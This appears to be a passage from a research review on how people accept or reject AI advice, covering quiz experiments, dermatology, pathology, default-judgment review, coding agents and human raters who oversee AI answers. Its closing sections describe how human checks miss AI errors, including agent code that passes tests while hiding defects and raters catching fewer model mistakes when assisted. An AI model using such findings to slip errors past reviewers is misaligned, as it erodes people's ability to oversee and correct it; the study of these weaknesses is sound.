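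If nothing the user can see distinguishes the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones, the benchmark equals the baseline and the possible gain is zero. The method's two losses are fractions of that gain, so they are undefined. A low d′ would then result from the task and the information on the screen, and the user could not raise it by taking more care.

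## What experiments find about overtrust and undertrust

The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, with about 41,800 decisions, mainly show undertrust. Users who disagreed with the AI adopted 34% of its correct answers and 20% of its incorrect ones, a gap of 14 percentage points. These pooled rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of 0.63, which means that users distinguished correct from incorrect advice only weakly and strongly favoured their own answers. A typical user's d′ may be somewhat higher, because the rates are pooled.

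In every 100 cases, the AI contradicted the user correctly about 21 times and wrongly about 13 times. At the pooled rates, users fixed seven of those 21 errors, kept the other 14, and gave up about three right answers. If giving up a right answer is as bad as keeping a wrong one, users would have done better to accept the AI's answer at every disagreement. If it is at least 1.3 times as bad, their caution was better than accepting every answer. Above about 2.7 times, they would have done best to ignore the AI.

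The datasets differ in task, users and AI:

| Task | Users | AI and its accuracy | Acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer and book reviews: positive or negative? (two datasets) | Online workers | Text classifier, 84% | Inferred |
| Hotel reviews: genuine or fake? | Online workers | Simple text classifier, 87% | Inferred |
| News headlines: true or false? | US public | ChatGPT 3.5, 52% | Inferred |
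| Offenders: rearrested within three years? | Online workers | Statistical model, 67% | Observed |
| Videos: real or deepfake? | Online participants | Winner of a detection contest, 78% | Observed |
| Skin lesions: cancerous or not? (two datasets) | Dermatologists | Image classifiers, 80% and 83% | Observed |
| Growths in the colon: which type? (two datasets) | Expert and less experienced endoscopists | Diagnostic system, 79% | Observed |

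"Observed" means users answered before and after seeing the advice. "Inferred" means the researchers compared users with a control group that had no AI.

Users tend to stay with their own answers in all ten datasets, but the strength of this tendency and users' discrimination both vary a great deal, as the hotel and book reviews discussed earlier illustrate. Berger and colleagues split users into low, middle and high performers by their accuracy without AI, and found no systematic difference between the groups in discrimination or bias, even though low performers have the most to gain from advice.

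All of these AI systems predate 2025, and users with the same habits would fall further short of a better system's accuracy. Suppose users who are right 69% of the time alone, roughly the average in these experiments, work with an AI that is right 95% of the time. If the users' errors are independent of the AI's, and they still accept 34% of the correct advice that contradicts them and 20% of the incorrect advice, they will be right 78% of the time, 17 points below the AI.

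### Newer systems and the same caution

People seem to follow stronger systems more often. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 online workers in ChatBench, a 2025 experiment that used multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers gave an answer and their confidence in it, saw a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy was 61% alone and 82% with AI.

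Workers paired with GPT-4o followed it in 70% of disagreements, compared with about 29% in the older datasets, but this was still not often enough. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time and workers using it were right 85.1% of the time, so they would have gained about three percentage points by copying every answer. Kong and colleagues also simulated a user who picks whichever answer is more likely to be correct, given the worker's stated confidence and the model's record on that question, which real workers can't see. The simulated user followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and was right 87.7% of the time.

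With Llama-3.1-8b, the real workers were right 79.5% of the time, 1.4 points more than the simulated user. The model alone was right 78.7% of the time. The workers probably chose better than the simulation because they could read the model's reasoning, which the simulation could not. So people can find useful signs of error in an answer's content, at least when the AI makes many errors.

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people who answered questions with help from AI systems showed little undertrust. They missed only 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to correct them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI. Some strong teams took too little advice and some weak ones took too much, while teams in the middle struck the best balance.

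### Experiments in which people follow bad advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found much higher acceptance of AI answers. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants solved seven puzzles that tempt people towards a quick wrong answer. A GPT-4o chat assistant was available beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way. Participants could choose whether to consult it and were free to give any answer.

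In the first experiment, run in a laboratory, 238 people could consult the assistant and 121 could not. The first group consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones.

| | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant gives the correct answer | 71.0% |
| Assistant gives the faulty answer | 31.5% |

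(The last two rows include puzzles on which participants did not consult the assistant.)

The 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence, because its faulty answer was the tempting one and some participants would have reached it by themselves. The group without the assistant provides a baseline for a rough correction. If the people who consulted the assistant would otherwise have been right 45.8% of the time, correct advice prevented about 87% of the errors they would have made, and faulty advice led them to abandon at least 56% of the right answers they would have given. The assumption is reasonable, because the published figures imply that participants were right about 45% of the time when they did not consult the assistant. After this correction, participants look better at telling good advice from bad than the raw rates suggest, but they still gave up more than half of their right answers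 when the assistant contradicted them.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested AI advice that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people recruited online answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They could always say that they didn't know. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model.

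In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat with recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, half of the participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

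| Experiment | "I don't know", without and with AI | Correct, without and with AI | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no money at stake | 17% and 1% | 28% and 10% | 64% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% and 2% | 33% and 17% | 48% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% and 2% | 28% and 11% | 61% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% and 8% | 27% and 16% | 41% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% and 1% | 27% and 7% | 74% |
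| 4, money at stake | 39% and 7% | 27% and 14% | 48% |

The last column divides the fall in correct answers by the share that people got right without AI. The result roughly estimates how often people who would have been right followed wrong advice instead. Without money at stake, it is about two-thirds overall, compared with 20% in Berger and colleagues' pooled data.

Many of these participants gave up answers they would have got right, so they were not just using the AI's guesses to fill gaps in their knowledge. They were also far more confident than people working alone. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 for people with AI and 30 for people working alone.

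### What wrong advice alone can't show

Because Marcoccia and colleagues gave participants almost no correct advice, their experiments can't measure discrimination. People who accept two-thirds of wrong answers might also accept two-thirds of right ones, in which case d′ is zero. Or they might accept 99% of right ones, in which case d′ is about 1.9 and they are fairly good at judging advice but strongly inclined to accept it.

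The effect of money is ambiguous for the same reason. When all the advice is wrong, rejecting more of it raises accuracy, even if people reject at random. Participants who stood to lose money may have looked harder for signs of error, or they may have become warier of everything the AI produced. Such general wariness would lower accuracy with a good AI.

It is also hard to say how unreasonable the participants were. Under the payment rule, answering was worthwhile for anyone who believed they had a better than even chance of being right. Someone who thought the AI was right 80% of the time would expect to gain six cents per question by copying it. That belief was wrong for Step 3.5 Flash but not absurd, because other models did better. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest one but were frequently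 right on the others. By the standard of strategy-graded reliance, some of this overtrust was a sensible guess about an unusually inaccurate model.

The experiments show that having an answer available can lead people to accept it when they would otherwise say "I don't know", even if nobody asked for it. A test that gives users only "accept" and "reject" buttons will miss this. But a test with only wrong advice yields only a false-acceptance rate, and deciding what to fix also requires knowing how often users accept correct advice.

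### How far apart the two groups of results are

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) falls between the two groups. Its participants worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, so they accepted 72% of the correct advice and 61% of the incorrect advice. Changing how the advice was presented affected how often participants followed it, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect advice.

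| | AI accuracy | Cases counted | Correct accepted | Incorrect accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, pooled | 77% | Disagreements | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 75% | All trials | 72% | 61% | 0.31 | −0.44 |
| Shaw and Nave, as published | About 50% | All consultations | 93% | 80% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Shaw and Nave, corrected | About 50% | Disagreements (estimated) | 87% | 56% | 0.95 | −0.63 |
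| Marcoccia and colleagues, no money at stake | Near 0% | Would-be right answers (estimated) | Unknown | 67% | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the first and fourth rows count roughly the same kind of case. They differ most in c, the leaning towards accepting or rejecting advice, which is 0.63 in one and −0.63 in the other. People in both had a similar weak-to-moderate ability to judge advice but leaned in opposite directions, so there is no general answer to whether people trust AI too much or too little. In every row with both rates, people accepted correct advice more often than incorrect advice, but they could not fully tell the two apart. A designer who only pushes users to accept more advice, or to reject more, would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

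### Why people hold on to an answer or give it up

Several causes probably push in each direction, and the experiments above differ in too many ways to isolate any one of them.

Commitment to a first answer is the most obvious reason for undertrust, but it can't be the whole explanation. In six of the ten datasets, people had already recorded an answer when the advice arrived, so accepting it meant admitting a mistake. People also underuse advice from other people. In a review cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, they typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although moving further would have made them more accurate. But people also leaned towards their own judgement in the four datasets where nobody asked for an answer first, and the ChatBench workers gave up their answers in 70% of disagreements with GPT-4o.

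The AI those workers used was much better than they were. People who have no answer of their own don't resist the AI's answer at all. Someone who can't remember what colour the turtle was has nothing to defend, and any specific answer looks better than none. Shaw and Nave's participants were in between, because they could work on a puzzle first or ask the assistant before thinking about it. Certifying an AI-written draft is often more like the film quiz than the skin-cancer studies, which is a reason to expect overtrust from reviewers who never form their own view.

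People also weigh their confidence in themselves against their confidence in the AI. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people in the US to plan four events, such as a staff retreat, and offered them plans written by GPT-4. The researchers had deleted a key step from every AI plan. People asked for the plan more often when they had more confidence in AI and less in themselves. Those who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but failed to check the advice thoroughly and missed important information. In a second experiment with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who saw the advice. Seeing it raised people's confidence in both themselves and the AI, though they received no information about whether the plan was any good.

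This suggests a loop in which accepting advice makes people more confident and more willing to accept the next piece. Consistent with this, Shaw and Nave found that people with the assistant were more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), and that their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the assistant's answers were wrong. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, but the loop depends on people not noticing errors, and better models don't obviously make errors easier to notice.

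In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a faulty answer, while scoring one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test cut the odds to about a quarter. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the assistant less often, but when they did, they were not reliably better at resisting its errors.

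Fluency is a popular explanation, but these experiments don't test it directly. A language model answers a question about an obscure film in the same assured prose it uses for an easy sum, and readers may take that prose as a sign of knowledge. Marcoccia and colleagues favour this account, but they also suggest that users may trust the AI, or that having a ready answer may make it feel easier to commit to one. Separating these explanations would require giving people the same wrong answer in confident and hesitant wording, then comparing how often they accept each version. *AI, Take the Wheel* offers some indirect evidence, since it found that the features of explanations that predicted a correct answer were different from those that won people's trust.

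Incentives are better understood because researchers have varied them deliberately. When Marcoccia and colleagues put money at stake, participants in the third experiment asked for advice less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3) and lost fewer right answers. Accuracy also rose in the fourth experiment, where participants could not avoid seeing the advice, so they must have overridden it more often. They still said "I don't know" far less than people without AI. The sums were tiny, and professionals who could lose their licence might react more strongly.

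Shaw and Nave's third experiment combined rewards with feedback after each puzzle, and gave people both correct and faulty advice. Faulty advice still lowered accuracy, though the rewards and feedback made people more likely to override it. The gains from incentives were larger when the assistant was right. This is mildly encouraging, because general suspicion of the AI would have reduced the benefit of its correct answers. In their second experiment, people worked under time pressure. Correct advice reduced the loss of accuracy from hurrying, while faulty advice lowered accuracy with or without time pressure.

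### Counting the same evidence twice

When a user and an AI agree, their agreement confirms less if they relied on the same evidence, even though it still feels like confirmation. In Berger and colleagues' pooled data, the person and the AI were both wrong in about ten cases out of 100, compared with the seven expected if their errors were independent.

Suppose a doctor looks at a scan and puts the odds that a growth is harmless at four to one, or 80%, and the AI gives the same odds. If the two relied on separate evidence, the odds multiply to 16 to one, or 94%. If the AI relied only on the same shadow the doctor saw, its answer adds nothing, and the probability is still 80%. A doctor who needs to be 90% sure, and who multiplies the odds in this second case too, will wrongly certify the result. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

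Kong and colleagues, most of them at MIT, built a model of it. The user and the AI each hold a set of clues about a yes/no question, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the user already has. Each of them has a capability τ, and someone who decides alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion. A user who ignores the overlap adds up the two sets of evidence as though they were separate, giving the AI's evidence a weight β. With full weight (β = 1), the AI makes this user less accurate whenever

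τ_AI < (2λ − 1) τ_user.

The AI can therefore do harm only if it is weaker than the user and the user already has more than half of its clues. At half weight (β = 0.5), the overlap must be more than three-quarters, so an undertrusting user is partly protected against double-counting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which presents a closely related model, reaches the same conclusion about weak AI systems and suggests withholding their advice when the overlap is large.

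However, the harm is small in ordinary cases, such as when a user is right 76% of the time alone and the AI is right 67% of the time.

| Share of the AI's clues that the user already has | Weight given to the AI | User's accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full | 79.9% |
| 90% | Full | 75.2% |
| 90% | Half | 75.9% |

When an AI shares most of its clues with the user, it loses nearly all of its value, but the user's accuracy falls by less than one point. The effect on the user's confidence may matter more than the effect on the answer, because a user who is too sure has less reason to order another test.

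MIT's announcement, published in Life Science Network's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026), emphasizes this danger and gives the example of a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as proof of a wrong diagnosis. The model explains how that could happen, but the ChatBench workers aren't an example of it. Kong and colleagues estimated that the workers already had about 7% of GPT-4o's clues and 13% of Llama-3.1-8b's, far below the level at which double-counting does harm. The overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data also ruled out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but didn't show how much of it they noticed. Undertrust held the workers back, since they gave the AI's evidence only about 0.29 of the weight it deserved.

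*AI, Take the Wheel* gives the clearest evidence of false confirmation. When one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the share of correct advice that the team failed to adopt rose from 3.9% to 64.5%. In these cases, the team overtrusted the agreeing system and undertrusted the correct advice in a single decision. An organisation that buys a second AI tool to check the first should expect the same problem, particularly if it shows users both answers after they have formed a view.

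### Disliking AI and following it anyway

In experiments on investment decisions at City St George's, University of London, people who said they disliked AI still followed its advice, which is consistent with the idea that people can rely on AI without trusting it. The Ukrainian news site Ракурс reported in November 2026 that seeing the advice as useful outweighed the dislike (*Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей, установили ученые*, "Dislike of artificial intelligence does not reduce its influence on people, scientists find").

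Musso and Kappes (2023) ran two experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. They asked participants whether they would prefer an AI or a human adviser. Participants then played an investment game for 32 or 26 rounds, with advice from one or the other, and were paid according to their results. This design lets researchers compare what people say about an adviser with how much the advice changes their decisions.

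Influence alone doesn't show overtrust or undertrust. If the advice was good, people who followed it despite their dislike were right to do so. The finding seems to conflict with Shaw and Nave's experiment, in which trust in AI predicted who followed faulty answers. This is probably because dislike and distrust are different attitudes. A person can resent AI, prefer a human adviser and still expect the AI to be right. Lee and See's definition of trust concerns that expectation, so a questionnaire that asks how people feel about AI may miss the belief that drives their decisions.

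Knowing that an adviser has a motive to mislead may not help much either. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people online chose between two invented index funds, one better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. How well people distinguished good advice from bad depends on how many would have chosen correctly without a chatbot. If that share were 60%, for example, the first chatbot would have changed the minds of about half of those who would have chosen badly, and the second about half of those who would have chosen well, so people would not have distinguished good advice from bad.

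The chatbot had as much influence when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbot.

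## Acceptance rates in medicine, law, software and AI oversight

Most participants in the experiments above answered puzzles or quiz questions unrelated to their work. Fewer studies give professionals tasks like their real ones, and those that do often report only final accuracy. Some report enough counts to calculate acceptance rates for both correct and incorrect outputs, which can change how the main result looks.

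### Doctors using tools more accurate than they are

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a question-answering tool that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight language model. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

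CORA was right and the physician wrong in 171 decisions, and the physicians adopted its answer in 110 of them (64%). In another 48, the physician was right and CORA wrong, and the physicians gave up their own answer in 17 (35%). These rates give a d′ of about 0.74 and a c of almost zero, which means the physicians had almost no leaning towards either their own answers or CORA's. The people in Berger and colleagues' pooled data judged contradicting advice less well (d′ of 0.43) and leaned strongly towards their own answers.

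Judged on accuracy alone, the physicians still trusted CORA too little. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have been about five percentage points more accurate if they had copied every answer.

A lung pathology trial shows a similar shortfall with a much more accurate tool. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without an image-reading AI called PulmoFoundation. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). That is closer to the error rate of a tool a hospital might buy than the 25% or 50% in most experiments. The researchers report that the final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 readings (77.5%).

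In 81 of the 93 cases, the pathologist had also made a wrong diagnosis without the AI. In the other 12, a pathologist who had been right alone adopted the AI's error. A pathologist had been right alone and the AI was wrong in at most 39 readings, so the false-acceptance rate among disagreements was at least 31%. The other rates in the table also follow from the published counts.

| | Dermatology | Lung pathology |
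|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of users alone | 71% | 83% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 87.5% | 98% |
| Accuracy of users with the AI | 83% | 91% |
| Correct AI answers that matched the user's final answer | 90% | 93% |
| Incorrect AI answers that matched the user's final answer | At most 66% | 78% |
| Correct advice accepted when it contradicted the user | 64% | About 57% |
| Incorrect advice accepted when it contradicted a right answer | 35% | At least 31% |

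The pathology rates for disagreements are less certain than those for dermatology because the pathologists made their unaided diagnoses in a separate session, and people do not always give the same answer twice. Of the diagnoses that were right unaided, 32 were wrong in the assisted session, and 20 of those errors were not adopted from the AI.

The dermatologists kept a right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 cases where it was right. Their review was therefore better than copying CORA only if accepting an error is more than about 2.2 times as bad as rejecting a correct answer. The pathologists avoided 26 of their AI's errors but missed 366 of its correct diagnoses, so for their review to be better, accepting an error would have to be more than 14 times as bad. That is hard to justify when either mistake leaves the patient with a wrong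 diagnosis, although some wrong diagnoses are far more dangerous than others.

The dermatologists also judged whether at least one of CORA's citations supported its answer. Their acceptance rates differed widely between answers they judged supported and those they judged unsupported.

| Physician's view of the citations | Correct advice accepted | Incorrect advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
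| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Both rates are higher in the first row, as expected from a change in response bias (c is −0.56 there and 0.91 in the second row). Relying more on CORA when its citations seemed sound was sensible, because it was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and 66% of the rest. But physicians were also much more likely to accept its errors when the citations seemed sound. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

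### Decisions made before the advice arrives

In an emergency, a recommendation may come too late to be accepted or rejected. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children. One clinician was left out of the analysis because of technical problems. A voice described each case for about 90 seconds, and the clinicians had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In half of the cases, a simulated AI displayed recommendations when the voice stopped, and these were right 75% of the time.

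In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. In the rest, the final answer matched 132 of 203 correct recommendations (65%) and 34 of 71 incorrect ones (48%). In 114 of these 166 matches, the clinician had chosen the answer before seeing the recommendation, so the percentages are not acceptance rates. Clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one 15 times after a correct recommendation, and from a right answer to the wrong one twice after an incorrect one. These counts are too small to show much about how well clinicians distinguished correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

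Mastrianni and colleagues found that clinicians' odds of answering correctly were about 1.8 times as high with the recommendations as with no AI. But the answers that clinicians settled on before the recommendation appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 56% for equally early answers without AI. The recommendation can't explain that difference, because clinicians hadn't seen it yet. The difference may be due to chance or to the rest of the display, which organised the patient's details as the voice reported them, although the same display without recommendations did not significantly improve accuracy.

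The clinicians disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered them, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because it forced a pause. A surgical resident worried about being afraid to contradict an AI of unknown accuracy in a real emergency.

Testers of this kind of tool should record when users made each decision and when the advice appeared. Without both times, a tool could appear to have a 65% acceptance rate even if every user decided before its advice appeared.

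### Trials that plant errors in the advice

Some trials deliberately give clinicians wrong advice, which is safer than waiting for an error on a ward. In one that NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive suggestions that were either error-free or contained clinically significant errors, and those who received the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The training did not make the physicians immune to bad advice, but the result is weak evidence of how often they accepted an error, because the score measured their reasoning as a whole. Both groups also had access to the AI, so the gap combines any benefit from good advice with any harm from bad advice.

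A more recent trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Seventy-two physicians with AI training each saw six cases, three of which had errors planted in the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw signals of how reliable the advice was. That group scored significantly higher, but because the scores were averaged over all six cases, it is unclear whether the signals helped physicians reject the errors, accept the good advice, or both.

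*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a larger experiment in which 259 clinicians in nine US states decided how to treat acute respiratory failure. They were right 62% of the time alone, and inaccurate AI predictions lowered their accuracy. Withholding those predictions reduced the harm, but clinicians then more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. Some may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would be an error of omission. The comparison concerns inaccurate predictions, so it doesn't measure how often clinicians accepted correct ones.

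The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a study of 223 health professionals that included both correct and incorrect AI advice. Incorrect advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level, and correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. The tenfold increase must refer to odds, unless the professionals were right less than a tenth of the time without AI. An odds ratio can't be converted into an acceptance rate without the underlying percentages.

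The problem predates language models. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reviews older radiology research in which incorrect prompts from early computer-aided detection software made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. Gaube and colleagues gave doctors human-written advice, labelled some of it as coming from an AI, and found that wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label. So at least part of the problem is how doctors respond to advice in general.

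### Law: reviewing default judgments

A court may issue a default judgment against a person who never responds to a lawsuit. In debt cases in Los Angeles, only about 6% of defendants respond, so court staff have to find any defects in the creditor's documents themselves, in about four minutes per case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks each case against seven legal requirements, recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the relevant passages. They tested it on 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. About half the students used the assistant.

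Averaged over the seven requirements, students working alone were right 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93% and students with the assistant 94%. The assisted students were also about a quarter faster. They did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though Worledge and colleagues did not show that this advantage was more than chance. If it is real, it is one of the few examples of complementarity in realistic work.

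Worledge and colleagues say that users caught most of the AI's mistakes, which puts the false-acceptance rate below 50%. Given the accuracies above, the correct-acceptance rate must have been between about 93% and 97%. The students distinguished correct recommendations from incorrect ones much better than most people in this literature, probably because the answers were in the documents and the assistant showed where to look. But about 100 of the assistant's 1,428 recommendations were wrong, and the students followed some of these on questions that unassisted students got right.

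The assistant's benefit varied by type of defect. Students with the assistant caught 17 of 18 requests for more money than the creditor had claimed, compared with 11 of 18 for students alone. Of the 11 defects that should have stopped a judgment, assisted students caught nine and students alone caught eight. With minor defects, the gain came mainly from approving sound filings, which students alone accepted 69% of the time and assisted students 82%. A court that counted only the defects its staff caught would have missed this last benefit.

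It is less clear what would happen in the court itself, because the students had more than twice as long per case as court staff have, used a checklist that the court does not normally use, and reviewed only 12 cases each. But the court's existing review sets a low standard. In a sample of 92 cases, the court had rejected none for failing these requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, which could show whether staff keep checking after many correct recommendations.

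### Software: judging a single line

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) directly reports acceptance rates for both correct and incorrect assertions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated condition. Eighty-six Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions generated by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions.

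The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of 0.62 and a c of −0.33. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study also accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they recognised correct ones more often.

Acceptance rates varied widely between individual assertions, which the averages don't show. One function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it looks plausible but fails if the first list contains a number twice, and 90% of the programmers who saw it accepted it. For another function, which checks brackets, programmers rejected both the correct assertion and the incorrect one about 82% of the time.

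Programmers spent about 123 seconds on an incorrect assertion when they rejected it and 97 seconds when they accepted it. In follow-up interviews with ten programmers, those who thought an assertion was wrong usually constructed a counterexample, often to confirm a suspicion they already had. Someone with no suspicion has little reason to look for one, which may be why plausible errors go unnoticed.

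### Software: supervising a coding agent

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and programmers now more often review whole pieces of work by agents, AI systems that write and edit code by themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the provided checks in two, and passed them but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers told participants that code could pass the checks without meeting every requirement.

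In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks that had a hidden defect and a recorded outcome.

| Step reached | Tasks | Share of the previous step |
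|---|---|---|
| The agent delivered code with a hidden defect | 71 | |
| The participant did more than run the required checks | 65 | 92% |
| The extra checking addressed a specific risk in the task | 40 | 62% |
| It produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. They handed over the other 43 tasks with the defect still in the code, a false-acceptance rate of 61%. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but failures most often came from checking the wrong thing. In 23 tasks, participants only reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five tasks, they had the evidence on the screen and did not see what it meant. A manager who counted tests run or minutes of activity would have concluded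 that most of these participants were supervising the agent properly.

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they recognised far more of the defects. They may have learned what to look for, or they may have guessed that the study contained traps, as one participant said. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, so a visible failure seemed to help only briefly. This evidence is weak because six people account for all 11 of those tasks.

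Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants rejected or needlessly rewrote correct code, so their study gives no correct-acceptance rate or d′. The defects also varied in difficulty (participants fixed 8% of the hardest and 75% of the easiest), so the 61% figure reflects these six defects more than coding agents in general.

### AI oversight: more help, fewer corrections

Companies that train AI systems also pay people to judge whether a model's answer is true, whether its plan is safe or whether it is lying. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 such judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items. They combined the answers of at least three people per item into a group answer and compared three conditions. In the first, people worked alone. In the second, top-N assistance, they saw up to three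 candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, with short reasons. In the third, iterative subtask delegation, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without assistance, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But the groups' accuracy moved in opposite directions depending on whether the model's own answer was right. The percentages for items the model got right can be calculated from the published totals.

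| | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with Sonnet: people alone | 76% | 36.7% |
| Compared with Sonnet: with candidate answers | 84% | 20.6% |
| Compared with Gemini: people alone | 78% | 36.2% |
| Compared with Gemini: with subtasks | 89% | 21.8% |

With candidate answers, the groups got about 190 more items right among those Sonnet had answered correctly, and about 220 fewer among those it had answered wrongly. These changes nearly cancel out if the group's answer is the final decision, but if people are there to catch the model's errors, the more relevant result is that they corrected over 40% fewer of them with assistance than without it.

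Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without identifying causal effects, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the change. They also note that they counted a model as right or wrong by the answer it gave on its own, which was not necessarily the one raters saw. On two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting people, so a rater could see a wrong suggestion on an item the model had got right. The percentages in the table are therefore not acceptance rates, and a d′ calculated from them would mean little.

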